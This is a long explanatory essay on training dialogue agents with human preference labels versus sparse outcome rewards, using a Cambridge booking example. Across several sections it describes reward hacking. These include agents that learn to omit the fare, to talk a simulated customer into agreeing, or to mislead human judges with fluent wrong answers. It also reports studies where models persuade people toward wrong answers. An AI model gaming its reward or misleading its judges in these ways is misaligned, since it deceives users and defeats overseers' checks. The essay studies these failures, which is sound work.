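# Training dialogue agents on sparse outcome rewards or on human feedback as they reach and pass human level

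## Human feedback, outcome rewards and self-training in dialogue agents

A dialogue agent, such as a booking assistant or customer-service agent, is a language model that pursues a task over several turns of conversation, often using software tools. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text, so developers train it further to make it a usable agent. This training requires a signal of which behaviour is better. The signal has mostly come from human feedback, meaning people's judgements of a model's outputs. Where software can check the result of a task, developers can instead use an outcome reward, which scores the result of a whole conversation rather than its individual steps. The question of how far outcome rewards can replace human feedback becomes more pressing as agents approach the ability of the people who judge them.

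Suppose a customer writes to a travel desk in Cambridge to book a table for three at a moderately priced British restaurant on Monday at 18:30, and a train to London that arrives before noon on Tuesday. An agent acting as the clerk has to ask for any details she leaves out, search the restaurant and train databases, and make both bookings. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) presented about 10,000 written conversations of roughly this kind, with crowdworkers playing both the tourists and the clerks.

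### Training on people's choices

Suppose the customer first writes only that she needs somewhere to eat on Monday. The agent generates two replies. One lists six restaurants with their prices, and the other asks what food she likes and how many people are coming. A person reads both and picks the better one, and this choice is called a preference label.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such labels. A crowdworker chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each of the model's turns, chose one, and continued from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, and the first batch of data contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant.

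Training involves far more replies than people could ever read, so developers use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts the choice a person would make. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

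Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring reply should be chosen about 73% of the time, and with a gap of two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out, a reply's score is meaningful only relative to those of other replies to the same prompt.

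With a reward model in hand, developers can run reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The agent generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the agent's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

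Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the agent in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the same agent before training began. The second term penalizes drift from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Developers want this penalty because the reward model only approximates human preferences and is most reliable for replies similar to the ones people labelled. An agent that optimizes hard against it can find replies that score well but that nobody would like.

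Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. For example, few people could write down a rule for how to break the news that the restaurant is full, but most could say which of two attempts is better. Lambert similarly notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one.

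### Training on a checked outcome

Besides an impression, the travel desk also produces a result that can be checked. When the conversation ends, a short program can check whether the database holds a table for three on Monday at 18:30. A verifiable reward is an outcome reward that a fixed program computes, with no person or model judging. The name comes from a 2024 project that Lambert worked on. The team first thought of calling it a "ground truth" reward, but a check can accept many different correct solutions. For example, any program that passes a set of tests counts as right, and many different conversations can end with the same booking.

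*Sparse Rewards Can Self-Train Dialogue Agents* (Lattimer, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) converts MultiWOZ into an environment called ToolWOZ, which has working search and booking tools, and lists the tool calls a correct agent would make in each conversation. Each listed call earns an equal share of a total score of 1. The Cambridge customer's errand might need four calls: find the restaurant, book it, find the train, and book it. An agent that does everything except book the train gets 0.75. A call counts if it includes all the required details, or if it and the listed call both return the same single database entry.

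The benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) is stricter. Its program compares the final state of the database with the state the correct changes would have produced, and also checks the agent's messages when the customer needed particular information. The score is all or nothing, so the agent that forgot the train would get 0.

In both designs the reward is sparse, meaning it arrives rarely. MultiWOZ conversations that span several kinds of errand average about 15 turns. Over those turns the agent would collect at most four rewards under the first design and one under the second. None of these rewards indicates which earlier question or remark led to it.

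Training of this kind takes more conversations than real customers would put up with, so developers usually use a language model as a user simulator, which plays the part of the customer. User simulators are older than current language models, and *MUSE* (2026) traces them to a 2007 system that managed the user's goals with handwritten rules. Lattimer and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a list of the customer's wishes and instructed it to reveal them piece by piece and to agree to a booking only once the agent had met all of them. In *τ-bench*, the simulator has no access to the agent's tool calls and the agent has no access to the simulator's instructions, so the agent has to get the details by asking.

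A rollout is one complete simulated conversation. The simplest way to use rollouts is to have the agent attempt the same task several times, keep only the conversations that ended in the right bookings, and train the agent to reproduce them. This is a form of self-training, which means training a model on its own outputs, selected or weighted by a reward. Researchers were already using self-training in 2022 on mathematics and other questions with known answers. JOSH, the method that Lattimer and colleagues propose, applies it to whole conversations.

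Other methods also use the failures. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same task. If two of eight attempts at the Cambridge errand succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The original version also divides these values by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training then makes the agent's words in the successes more likely and those in the failures less likely.

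If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, each attempt's reward equals the average and the agent learns nothing. Barber and Denain report in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that people who build such tasks professionally often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. An outcome reward can therefore make an occasional success frequent, but it can't do much for an agent that never gets the booking right.

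In self-play, copies of the same model play all sides of a game or conversation, as in DeepMind's Go programs. The booking setup isn't self-play in this sense, because the customer is normally a separate model that stays fixed during training.

### People, programs and model judges

A model judge, another language model that grades the agent, is a third source of reward besides people and fixed programs. A developer could give it the transcript of the Cambridge conversation, for example. If the judge works through a written list of criteria, such as whether the agent stated the fare before booking and whether it offered an alternative when the first restaurant was full, the score is a rubric reward. Lambert prints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria include naming exactly five artefacts, which a fixed program could almost check, and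 conveying a sense of intrigue, which no fixed program could check.

The field's terms do not separate these sources consistently. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses "LLM-judge" for both reward models and prompted judges, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) calls both "learned evaluators", as opposed to "programmatic verifiers". Barber and Denain use "grader" for software tests as well as models with rubrics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes between reward models, rule-based checks and model judges.

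Whether a training signal replaces human feedback depends on where its standard of success comes from. A reward model is software, but it predicts people's choices, so it is still an indirect form of human feedback. A score from a model judge depends on another model's assessment, and the booking check depends on the contents of a database. "Training without human feedback" can describe either of the last two, but a good result with one is not evidence that the other would have done as well.

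They also differ in price and in the errors they make. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a strong model costs under one cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but biased, and the agent learns the bias. A fixed program reliably measures what it checks and gives no information about anything else. The ToolWOZ check would give a full score to an agent that booked the right train and then told the customer the wrong departure time.

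Any of the three can lead to reward hacking, where an agent scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Programs that check answers are generally harder to exploit than learned scores, but they exist for fewer tasks. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* lists proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers among the cases with no exact checker. Human feedback and model judges remain the usual source of reward in such cases.

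### The claim that agents will outgrow human feedback

Lattimer and colleagues argue that meaningful human feedback becomes "increasingly challenging and costly" to acquire as base models improve. They add that in certain domains agents "may eventually exceed human capabilities", which would make traditional methods impractical. They propose self-training on sparse rewards instead.

These claims need separate evidence. The first concerns a trend in the price and reliability of labels. Supporting it would require data on what a useful label costs and how often competent judges agree, for both weaker and stronger models. Bai and colleagues expected in 2022 that the very best replies would get harder to identify as quality rose. Their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored highly, but part of the drop may be because such pairs were rare in the training data and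 close in quality.

The second claim holds only if agents are better than people at the task and people can no longer tell good work from bad. Agents can surpass people at a task while people can still judge the results. For example, a customer who could not have found the best connection to London can still see that the train arrives before noon. If judging is easier than doing, human feedback could stay useful for some time after agents overtake the people who give it, though how long probably depends a lot on the task.

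"Human-level dialogue" could mean that an agent passes for a person, completes tasks as well as a person, or persuades and negotiates as well as a person. An agent can reach any of these levels without the others, and human judges may evaluate an agent well when it is superhuman in one sense but poorly when it is superhuman in another.

Lattimer and colleagues also give a simpler reason for using outcome rewards: preference labels are expensive, and tool use has a "crisp" notion of success anyway. This reason applies to weak and strong agents alike, so it could hold even if both parts of the larger claim were false. Agents might also fail to learn from sparse rewards what they used to learn from the labels, even if both parts were true.

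Self-training without new human feedback can still depend on human input. Budzianowski and colleagues designed the templates used to generate the tourists' errands, and 1,249 crowdworkers contributed to the conversations. Lattimer and colleagues took their goals from that collection, then wrote the seven search and booking tools, the simulated customer's instructions and the rule for what counts as a correct call. In one case, their self-training started from the instruction-following version of Meta's Llama 3, which Lambert lists among the models already tuned on preference data.

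Commercial developers buy training tasks on a large scale. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at the companies that sell them these tasks, and several put the price of a single task, including its grader, at roughly $200 to $2,000. The interviewees found it fairly easy to hire experts but harder to manage them and check their work. A $1,000 task costs as much as several hundred preference labels at a few dollars each. But labels work best on replies from the current version of a model or a close relative, so developers have to keep buying new ones as the model changes. A working grader can score new rollouts for as long as the agent can still learn from the task.

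## Theory: what a preference label and an outcome reward can each teach

To train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, developers look for scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible. If $y_c$ is the reply a person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected, each label contributes the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen reply scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Lambert shows that minimizing the average loss is the same as fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood.

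Under the model, an even split among judges means that two replies are about equally good. But judges also split evenly when they can't tell that one reply is much better. Suppose one reply gives the Cambridge customer the right departure time and another gives a wrong one, and the judges have no timetable. Their labels match those for two equally good replies, so the reward model learns a score gap near zero in both cases. This does no harm if the replies really are equal.

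### The price of a preference label

Suppose one of two replies really is better and a judge picks it with probability $p$. Count each correct choice as +1 and each wrong one as −1. Over many labels the average settles at $2p-1$, while the random variation in the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. For the signal to stand out from the variation, the number of labels has to grow as

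$$n \propto \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

At $p = 0.75$ the right-hand side is 4, and at $p = 0.55$ it is 100, so a judge whose accuracy drops from 75% to 55% needs 25 times as many labels to convey the same information. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, guarantees that a majority vote is right at least 95% of the time with 24 labels in the first case and 600 in the second. The exact numbers are smaller, 9 and about 270, and their ratio is slightly larger. At one dollar per label, the low end of Lambert's estimate, settling one comparison would cost $9 at 75% accuracy and about $270 at 55%.

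Developers rarely buy hundreds of votes on one pair. They usually collect one label on each of many pairs and let the model pool them. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same scaling for this case. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an agent on preference labels without a separate reward model. In their setup the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that chance reverses each one with probability $\varepsilon$. With a version of DPO that corrects for the reversals, the agent's average reward falls short of the best achievable by an amount of order

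$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in training. If $\varepsilon = 1-p$, then $1-2\varepsilon = 2p-1$, and holding the shortfall constant again requires $n$ to grow as $1/(2p-1)^2$. The proof assumes a simplified agent, a known error rate below one half, and training data that cover the relevant kinds of reply. I.e., it describes how the cost scales, and it can't tell a developer how many labels to buy.

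Estimates of the error rate in real labels vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags about 39% of 321,600 human labels in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data as probably noisy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. Under the scaling rule, a 39% error rate would require about 20 times as many labels as perfect labeling would, and a 20% rate a little under three times as many. Close calls may explain some of the gap between the estimates, because an algorithm can flag them as noise even though neither choice was a mistake.

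Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error when labels are plentiful. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed labels on purpose and found that the models' performance hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. Their confidence did change, and the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Both results follow from simple arithmetic. If people prefer a reply with probability $q$ and chance reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the share in its favour becomes

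$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With 30% of labels reversed, a 90% preference for the better reply becomes a 66% preference, so a reward model with enough data still ranks that reply first. With 50% reversed, the labels favor neither reply, and the model can't learn which is better from any number of them.

None of this shows that $p$ falls as agents improve. It might fall because the two replies get closer in quality, because the work gets too hard for the judges, or both. Only the second cause would leave a large difference in quality that the labels don't reflect.

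### Errors that more labels make worse

When judges are right less than half the time, adding labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If $p = 0.45$ for some kind of reply, the majority of 270 labels favors the worse reply about 95% of the time, and additional labels make the reward model more confident in the mistake.

Judges can have high average accuracy and still make systematic errors of this kind. Suppose 90% of the pairs are ordinary, and judges label 90% of those correctly. In the other 10%, a fluent wrong answer competes with a hesitant right one, and judges label only 30% correctly. Their overall accuracy is 84%. A reward model that can recognize the second kind of pair will learn to prefer the fluent wrong answer there, and an agent trained against it would be rewarded for producing more such answers. Experimenters have since misled human judges in roughly this way.

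Most methods that correct for noise assume that errors are random and occur at a single rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate error rate for each pair from features such as the length of the replies, on the grounds that long replies are harder to judge. This should help where some judgements are merely noisier than others. Labels alone may not reveal an error rate above one half, though. If 45 of 100 judges prefer reply A and 55 prefer reply B, A could be better and the judges 45% accurate, or B could be better and the judges 55% accurate. To tell these cases apart, someone has to find out which reply was right.

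### What one pass or fail can teach

An outcome reward avoids the judge, but it conveys little per conversation. If an agent succeeds with probability $s$, the information in one pass/fail result is

$$H(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. The maximum is one bit, at a 50% success rate. At 5% it is 0.29 bits, because a failure was expected anyway, and at 1% it is 0.08. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time also gets only 0.29 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) points out that this could be a problem for training agents from competent to highly reliable.

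The information in a preference label can also be measured in bits. If two replies are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, a label from a judge with accuracy $p$ carries $1 - H(p)$ bits about which is better. That is 0.19 bits at $p = 0.75$ and 0.007 bits at $p = 0.55$. So a reliable check on an agent that succeeds one time in 20 gives more information per use than a label from a judge with 75% accuracy. But the label compares two replies at one point in a conversation, while the check scores everything the agent did.

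Partial credit somewhat increases the maximum information a reward can carry. Under ToolWOZ's scoring, the Cambridge errand has five possible scores, so its reward could carry at most 2.3 bits. According to the Oxford Martin essay, a model probably can't extract more than a few useful bits even from a finely graded reward.

The longer an attempt is, the less information the reward provides per token (a word or piece of a word). A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a reward, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. The essay estimates about three bits per token for the first stage of training, when a model learns to continue text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to a whole training run on mathematics, where about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits.

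Given how few bits a reward carries, it is somewhat surprising that training on outcomes works as well as it does. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on school mathematics while allowing only 13 numbers to change. Outcome rewards raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training it to imitate worked solutions, also with only 13 numbers, raised it to 83%. They explain the difference by arguing that a worked solution contains much detail that is irrelevant to being right, which the model cannot distinguish from the parts that matter, whereas a reward contains far less information but all of it concerns success.

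*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, reaches a similar conclusion, but says a few well-targeted bits are enough only if the model is already close to the desired behaviour. Outcome rewards could not teach a model English from scratch. Morris and colleagues also mention that the model family they used may have seen similar problems before, in which case training the 13 numbers may mostly have brought out an existing skill. This suggests that what outcome rewards can teach a dialogue agent depends heavily on what it has already learned from earlier training, including training on human feedback.

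### One group of eight rollouts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two successes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Some implementations, including the one *DeltaTTG* (2026) uses for one of its models, divide by the sample standard deviation instead, which would give +1.62 and −0.54. The two successes have the same total weight as the six failures.

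If only one attempt in eight succeeds, that success gets +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore puts extra weight on tasks the agent nearly always fails, and equally on tasks it nearly always passes. Lambert writes that researchers disagree about this division. Some drop it to remove the bias, but this also gives less weight to rare successes on hard tasks, which may be the most useful ones.

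For an agent with a 5% success rate, all eight rollouts in a group fail with probability $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, so about two thirds of the groups provide no learning signal. With 64 rollouts per group, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the probability falls to about 4%, but each task takes eight times as much compute. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes the common practice of keeping only rollouts with a nonzero advantage and waiting for a full batch of them before updating the model. This keeps the updates informative, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute.

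Increasing the group size doesn't help if the success rate is exactly zero. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a mathematical model of GRPO, where behaviour the agent never produces can't become more likely. A person comparing two failed conversations could still say which one came closer, so preference labels keep an advantage on tasks far beyond the agent's ability.

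### When the check is wrong

Rad and colleagues also ask what happens when a checker makes mistakes. They define

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of good attempts that pass and FPR is the share of bad attempts that pass. In their model the agent improves if $J$ is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. As long as $J$ stays positive, errors slow the training down without lowering the accuracy it eventually reaches. They trained a small model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of $J$, as predicted.

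For a checker that errs equally often in both directions, $J$ equals $2p-1$, the quantity that determines how many preference labels are needed. So people and programs both have to be right more often than chance on the cases that matter.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the damage above that threshold can be gradual. With random errors in both directions, a model's best average score on unit tests was 0.89 at a 5% error rate, 0.87 at 30% and 0.85 at 40%. At 50%, where the check is no better than chance, it was 0.78. These runs mostly used a single random seed, so the small differences don't mean much.

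I think these results are too reassuring about fixed programs, whose mistakes typically aren't random. In every rollout, the ToolWOZ check ignores the departure time the agent tells the customer. $J$ can be high on average even if one kind of bad conversation always passes, and the reward then does nothing to correct that kind. Rad and colleagues expect checks on code to get worse as problems get harder, because the tests cover less of what a program might do.

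### Which turn earned the reward

Even a perfect check doesn't show which part of a conversation made the difference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Basic GRPO applies the same advantage to every token the agent wrote in a rollout. Suppose the agent asks sensible questions, books the right restaurant and then forgets the train. Under an all-or-nothing check the rollout fails, and in the group above each of those questions gets −0.58. If an agent gives a confusing answer early on but recovers and passes the check, that answer gets +1.73.

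Comparing rollouts corrects some of this. Suppose the agent asks about the arrival time in both successes and in three of the six failures. The question's total credit is $2 \times 1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 \approx +1.73$, so training makes it more likely. Suppose the agent also remarks on the weather in one success and three failures. The remark's total credit is $1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 \approx 0$, which is correct if the remark has no effect on the booking. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) generalizes this argument and concludes that credit for individual steps can emerge from group statistics alone.

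But it emerges slowly in groups of eight. If the agent remarks on the weather at random in half of all conversations, the remark has a one-in-four chance of appearing in both successes, which makes it look useful. Longer conversations contain more such coincidences, and averaging them out takes more groups.

Developers can also score each step, which researchers call a process reward. *DeepSeekMath* tried this on mathematics, giving each token the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end at or after it. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), an agent trained with process rewards only needs a reasonable chance of taking the next correct step from a partly correct answer, whereas one trained with outcome rewards has to find whole correct answers. For example, an agent that handles each of ten turns correctly 75% of the time gets all ten right in under 6% of conversations.

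Preference labels include some of this detail because Anthropic's crowdworkers compared replies at each turn. But they had to judge a reply before they knew how the conversation would end, which is harder than judging a finished booking.

### Producing and checking

A person can often check an answer that they could not have produced. Finding the cheapest route across Europe with four hotel bookings may take hours, while checking that a proposed route fits the dates and budget takes minutes. When checking is easier than solving, a judge can supervise an agent that is better than the judge at the task. A reliable check also makes repeated attempts much more useful. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 tries, and the checker then only has to find it.

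This argument supports human feedback as much as it supports program checks. Anyone who argues that outcome rewards must replace human feedback at human level needs to show that the gap is small for the task.

Machine-checked proofs are an extreme example. In 2026, AI systems produced many proofs in languages such as Lean, where a program checks every step and can confirm a proof it could never have found. These proofs are not evidence about dialogue, because passing the checker completely establishes an exactly stated theorem, and nobody has an exact statement of what it means to have served a customer well.

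The gap between judging and doing also gets smaller for unfinished work, because judging a conversation halfway through requires predicting how it will go, which can be as hard as carrying it on. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note that computing the exact value of a partial answer is typically intractable, so developers train a model to estimate it. They show that small errors in these estimates can build up when the estimates guide a model as it writes. In one of their examples, the damage grows with the size of the error times the square root of the length, so a 1% error that hardly matters over 100 steps can matter a lot over 10,000. A method that sometimes goes back and erases earlier steps avoids much of this damage. Their results concern writing with a checker's help rather than training, but they suggest that using step-by-step scores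 to solve credit assignment creates problems of its own.

The program checks for customer service also rely less on this gap than they seem to, because a person has already solved each task. ToolWOZ checks the agent's calls against a list of correct calls prepared in advance, and *τ-bench* compares the database with a known correct result. To train agents beyond what people can do, developers need checks that measure success without a known solution, such as the price in a negotiated deal or the winner of a game.

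### Both signals as proxies

Developers want the Cambridge customer to end up with the right bookings and a correct understanding of them. Preference labels reward whatever persuades the judge, while the booking check rewards any conversation that puts the right entries in the database. Both rewards correlate with the developers' goal in the conversations an agent produces before training, but training changes which conversations it produces, so the correlations may not hold afterward.

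Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimized agent has become better at earning the reward, even on new examples, but the reward no longer tracks the goal. Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimization by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, an agent trained against one reward model stopped improving on the other's scores. This test can reveal the quirks of a single reward model, but not a mistake that the judges share, because both halves of the data contain it.

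Human feedback is likely to pull an agent away from the goal when pleasing the judge is easier than improving the work. The risk is small when judges can verify the work, and grows when they lack the time, information or skill to do so. It probably also grows with the agent's ability. A better agent makes fewer mistakes that judges can catch, so more of the remaining difference in reward comes from tone and apparent confidence.

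A database comparison is not affected by the agent's tone, so the main concern with a program check is what it leaves out. Asking the customer which time suits her probably helps the agent make the right booking, so training should preserve that habit even though the check doesn't reward it directly. A friendly greeting has little effect on the result, but a penalty for drifting from the original model tends to preserve it. Training is more likely to remove the habit of reading the fare aloud before booking. If simulated customers sometimes change their minds when they hear the price, and the check still counts only the original booking as correct, the agent gets more reward by not mentioning the fare.

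A simulated customer can also make the reward depend partly on how a language model responds to persuasion, even if the program that checks the final database is perfect. If the customer has to agree before the agent books, the agent may learn to talk the model into agreeing, and the database would look the same whether or not it did. A game score avoids this problem if winning is the whole goal, and self-play has some theoretical guarantees in two-player zero-sum games. A closed deal works less well as a reward because a negotiator usually cares about more than the price.

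Developers can fix a program check once they notice what it omits, for example by requiring the agent to state the correct fare. The reward doesn't help them notice, because it rises whether or not the agent gets the omitted part right. They need another measure of success that the agent hasn't trained on, and for most customer conversations the obvious candidate is still a person reading the transcript.

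## Studies of human judges: cost, agreement and errors on strong models

A person reading the transcript is a useful check only if she can tell good work from bad. Lattimer and colleagues expect telling them apart to get harder as agents reach human level. Researchers have compared agents with people most carefully on two conversational abilities, passing as human and persuading people.

### Passing for a person

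UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a controlled version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which Cameron Jones, Ben Bergen and their team ran with nearly 500 people. Interrogators chatted with a person and a language model simultaneously for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, prompted to play a character, 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was chosen 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The models that passed also passed in a replication with 15-minute conversations.

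The instructions mattered a lot. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of the time. GPT-4o, which Lattimer and colleagues used to simulate customers, won 21%, slightly less than ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. Bergen says the successful models won partly by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

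*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, where the language and culture were expected to give the model away. In their final judgements, judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. This is consistent with guessing, but with so few games it is also consistent with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants picked the real group discussion over a generated one 61% of the time.

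Models do worse under other conditions. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025), which set no time limit, only one participant mistook an older model from the GPT-4 family for a person. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested speech, the best system passed as human 38% of the time, while real speakers passed 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

Current models can pass for people in short written conversations when told how to behave. This has little bearing on whether people can judge their work, since a customer can check her booking without knowing whether a person or a model made it.

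### Persuading people

The evidence on whether models are more persuasive than people used to be mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between the two, and results varied a lot across the studies it pooled. In many comparisons, the human persuaders also had little reason to try hard.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid both human persuaders and quiz takers. They recruited 1,242 people, most of whom took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. A human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with the quiz taker and argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. The gap was wider for wrong answers,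 which they chose 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people became more resistant when it argued for wrong answers. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much better persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the political issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved listeners' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat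 on a neutral topic. The models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the model that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place. They still trailed by 4.1 points. But they matched a model that the researchers limited to the debaters' pace, about 55 words per reply with a 92-second wait. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second. Most of the models' advantage therefore probably came from how much they could say in the time available.

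Hackenburg and colleagues also gave listeners a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity. But in a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

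These results show that models can persuade strangers by text at least as well as very good human persuaders. They don't show the same for negotiation, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested. They also don't show that an agent completes errands as well as a clerk. The closest result to that is from the quiz, where people got 70.2% of answers right alone, 78.0% when a human argued for the right answer, and 82.4% when Claude did.

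Listeners in the political conversations mostly could not tell when a persuader said something false. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. Training an agent on listeners' ratings of how much they had learned would therefore reward it for making more claims, whether or not they were true.

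### What a judgement costs

Lambert estimates that a preference label costs from about $1 to more than $10 in 2026, which is consistent with the payments for harder judgements in an earlier experiment. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid $3 for a correct three-minute judgement about a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. They paid up to $9 for a ten-minute judgement about a computer program. At most, this was $60 an hour for the reading questions and $54 for the programs.

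Skilled people can cost far more than that. Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary online workers £12 an hour, the debaters £30 and the professional canvassers £140, before prizes. They paid these people to persuade rather than judge, but judges from the same groups would presumably expect similar rates. At those rates, a three-minute judgement would cost £0.60 from an online worker and £7 from a canvasser.

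The expensive judge may still cost less overall, because the number of labels needed rises steeply as accuracy approaches 50%. If the online worker is right 55% of the time, a judge at nearly 12 times the price is worth hiring if she is right at least about two thirds of the time. An expert's price is harder to justify when the cheap judge is more accurate.

Agents can also make judging more expensive by writing more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models without limits made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down model made about 12. If checking a claim takes one minute, an online worker would take 37 minutes, at a cost of £7.40, to check a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Checking the slowed-down model would take 12 minutes and cost £2.40. The extra cost comes from the amount of text, so it would arise even if the judge knew more about the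 subject than the agent.

Prices from separate studies can't confirm that useful feedback gets more expensive as models improve, because the studies differ in tasks, pay rates and dates. A proper test would compare the cost of equally accurate labels on replies from older and newer models.

### Agreement between crowdworkers and experts

Paying for experts helps less if the experts disagree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had labelled each comparison. The two experts, who could also choose a tie, disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons.

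Jha's main analysis includes only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. Even on these, experts and crowdworkers gave different answers 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha treats the 9.2% as a minimum because comparisons on which both pairs agree internally are likely to be easier.

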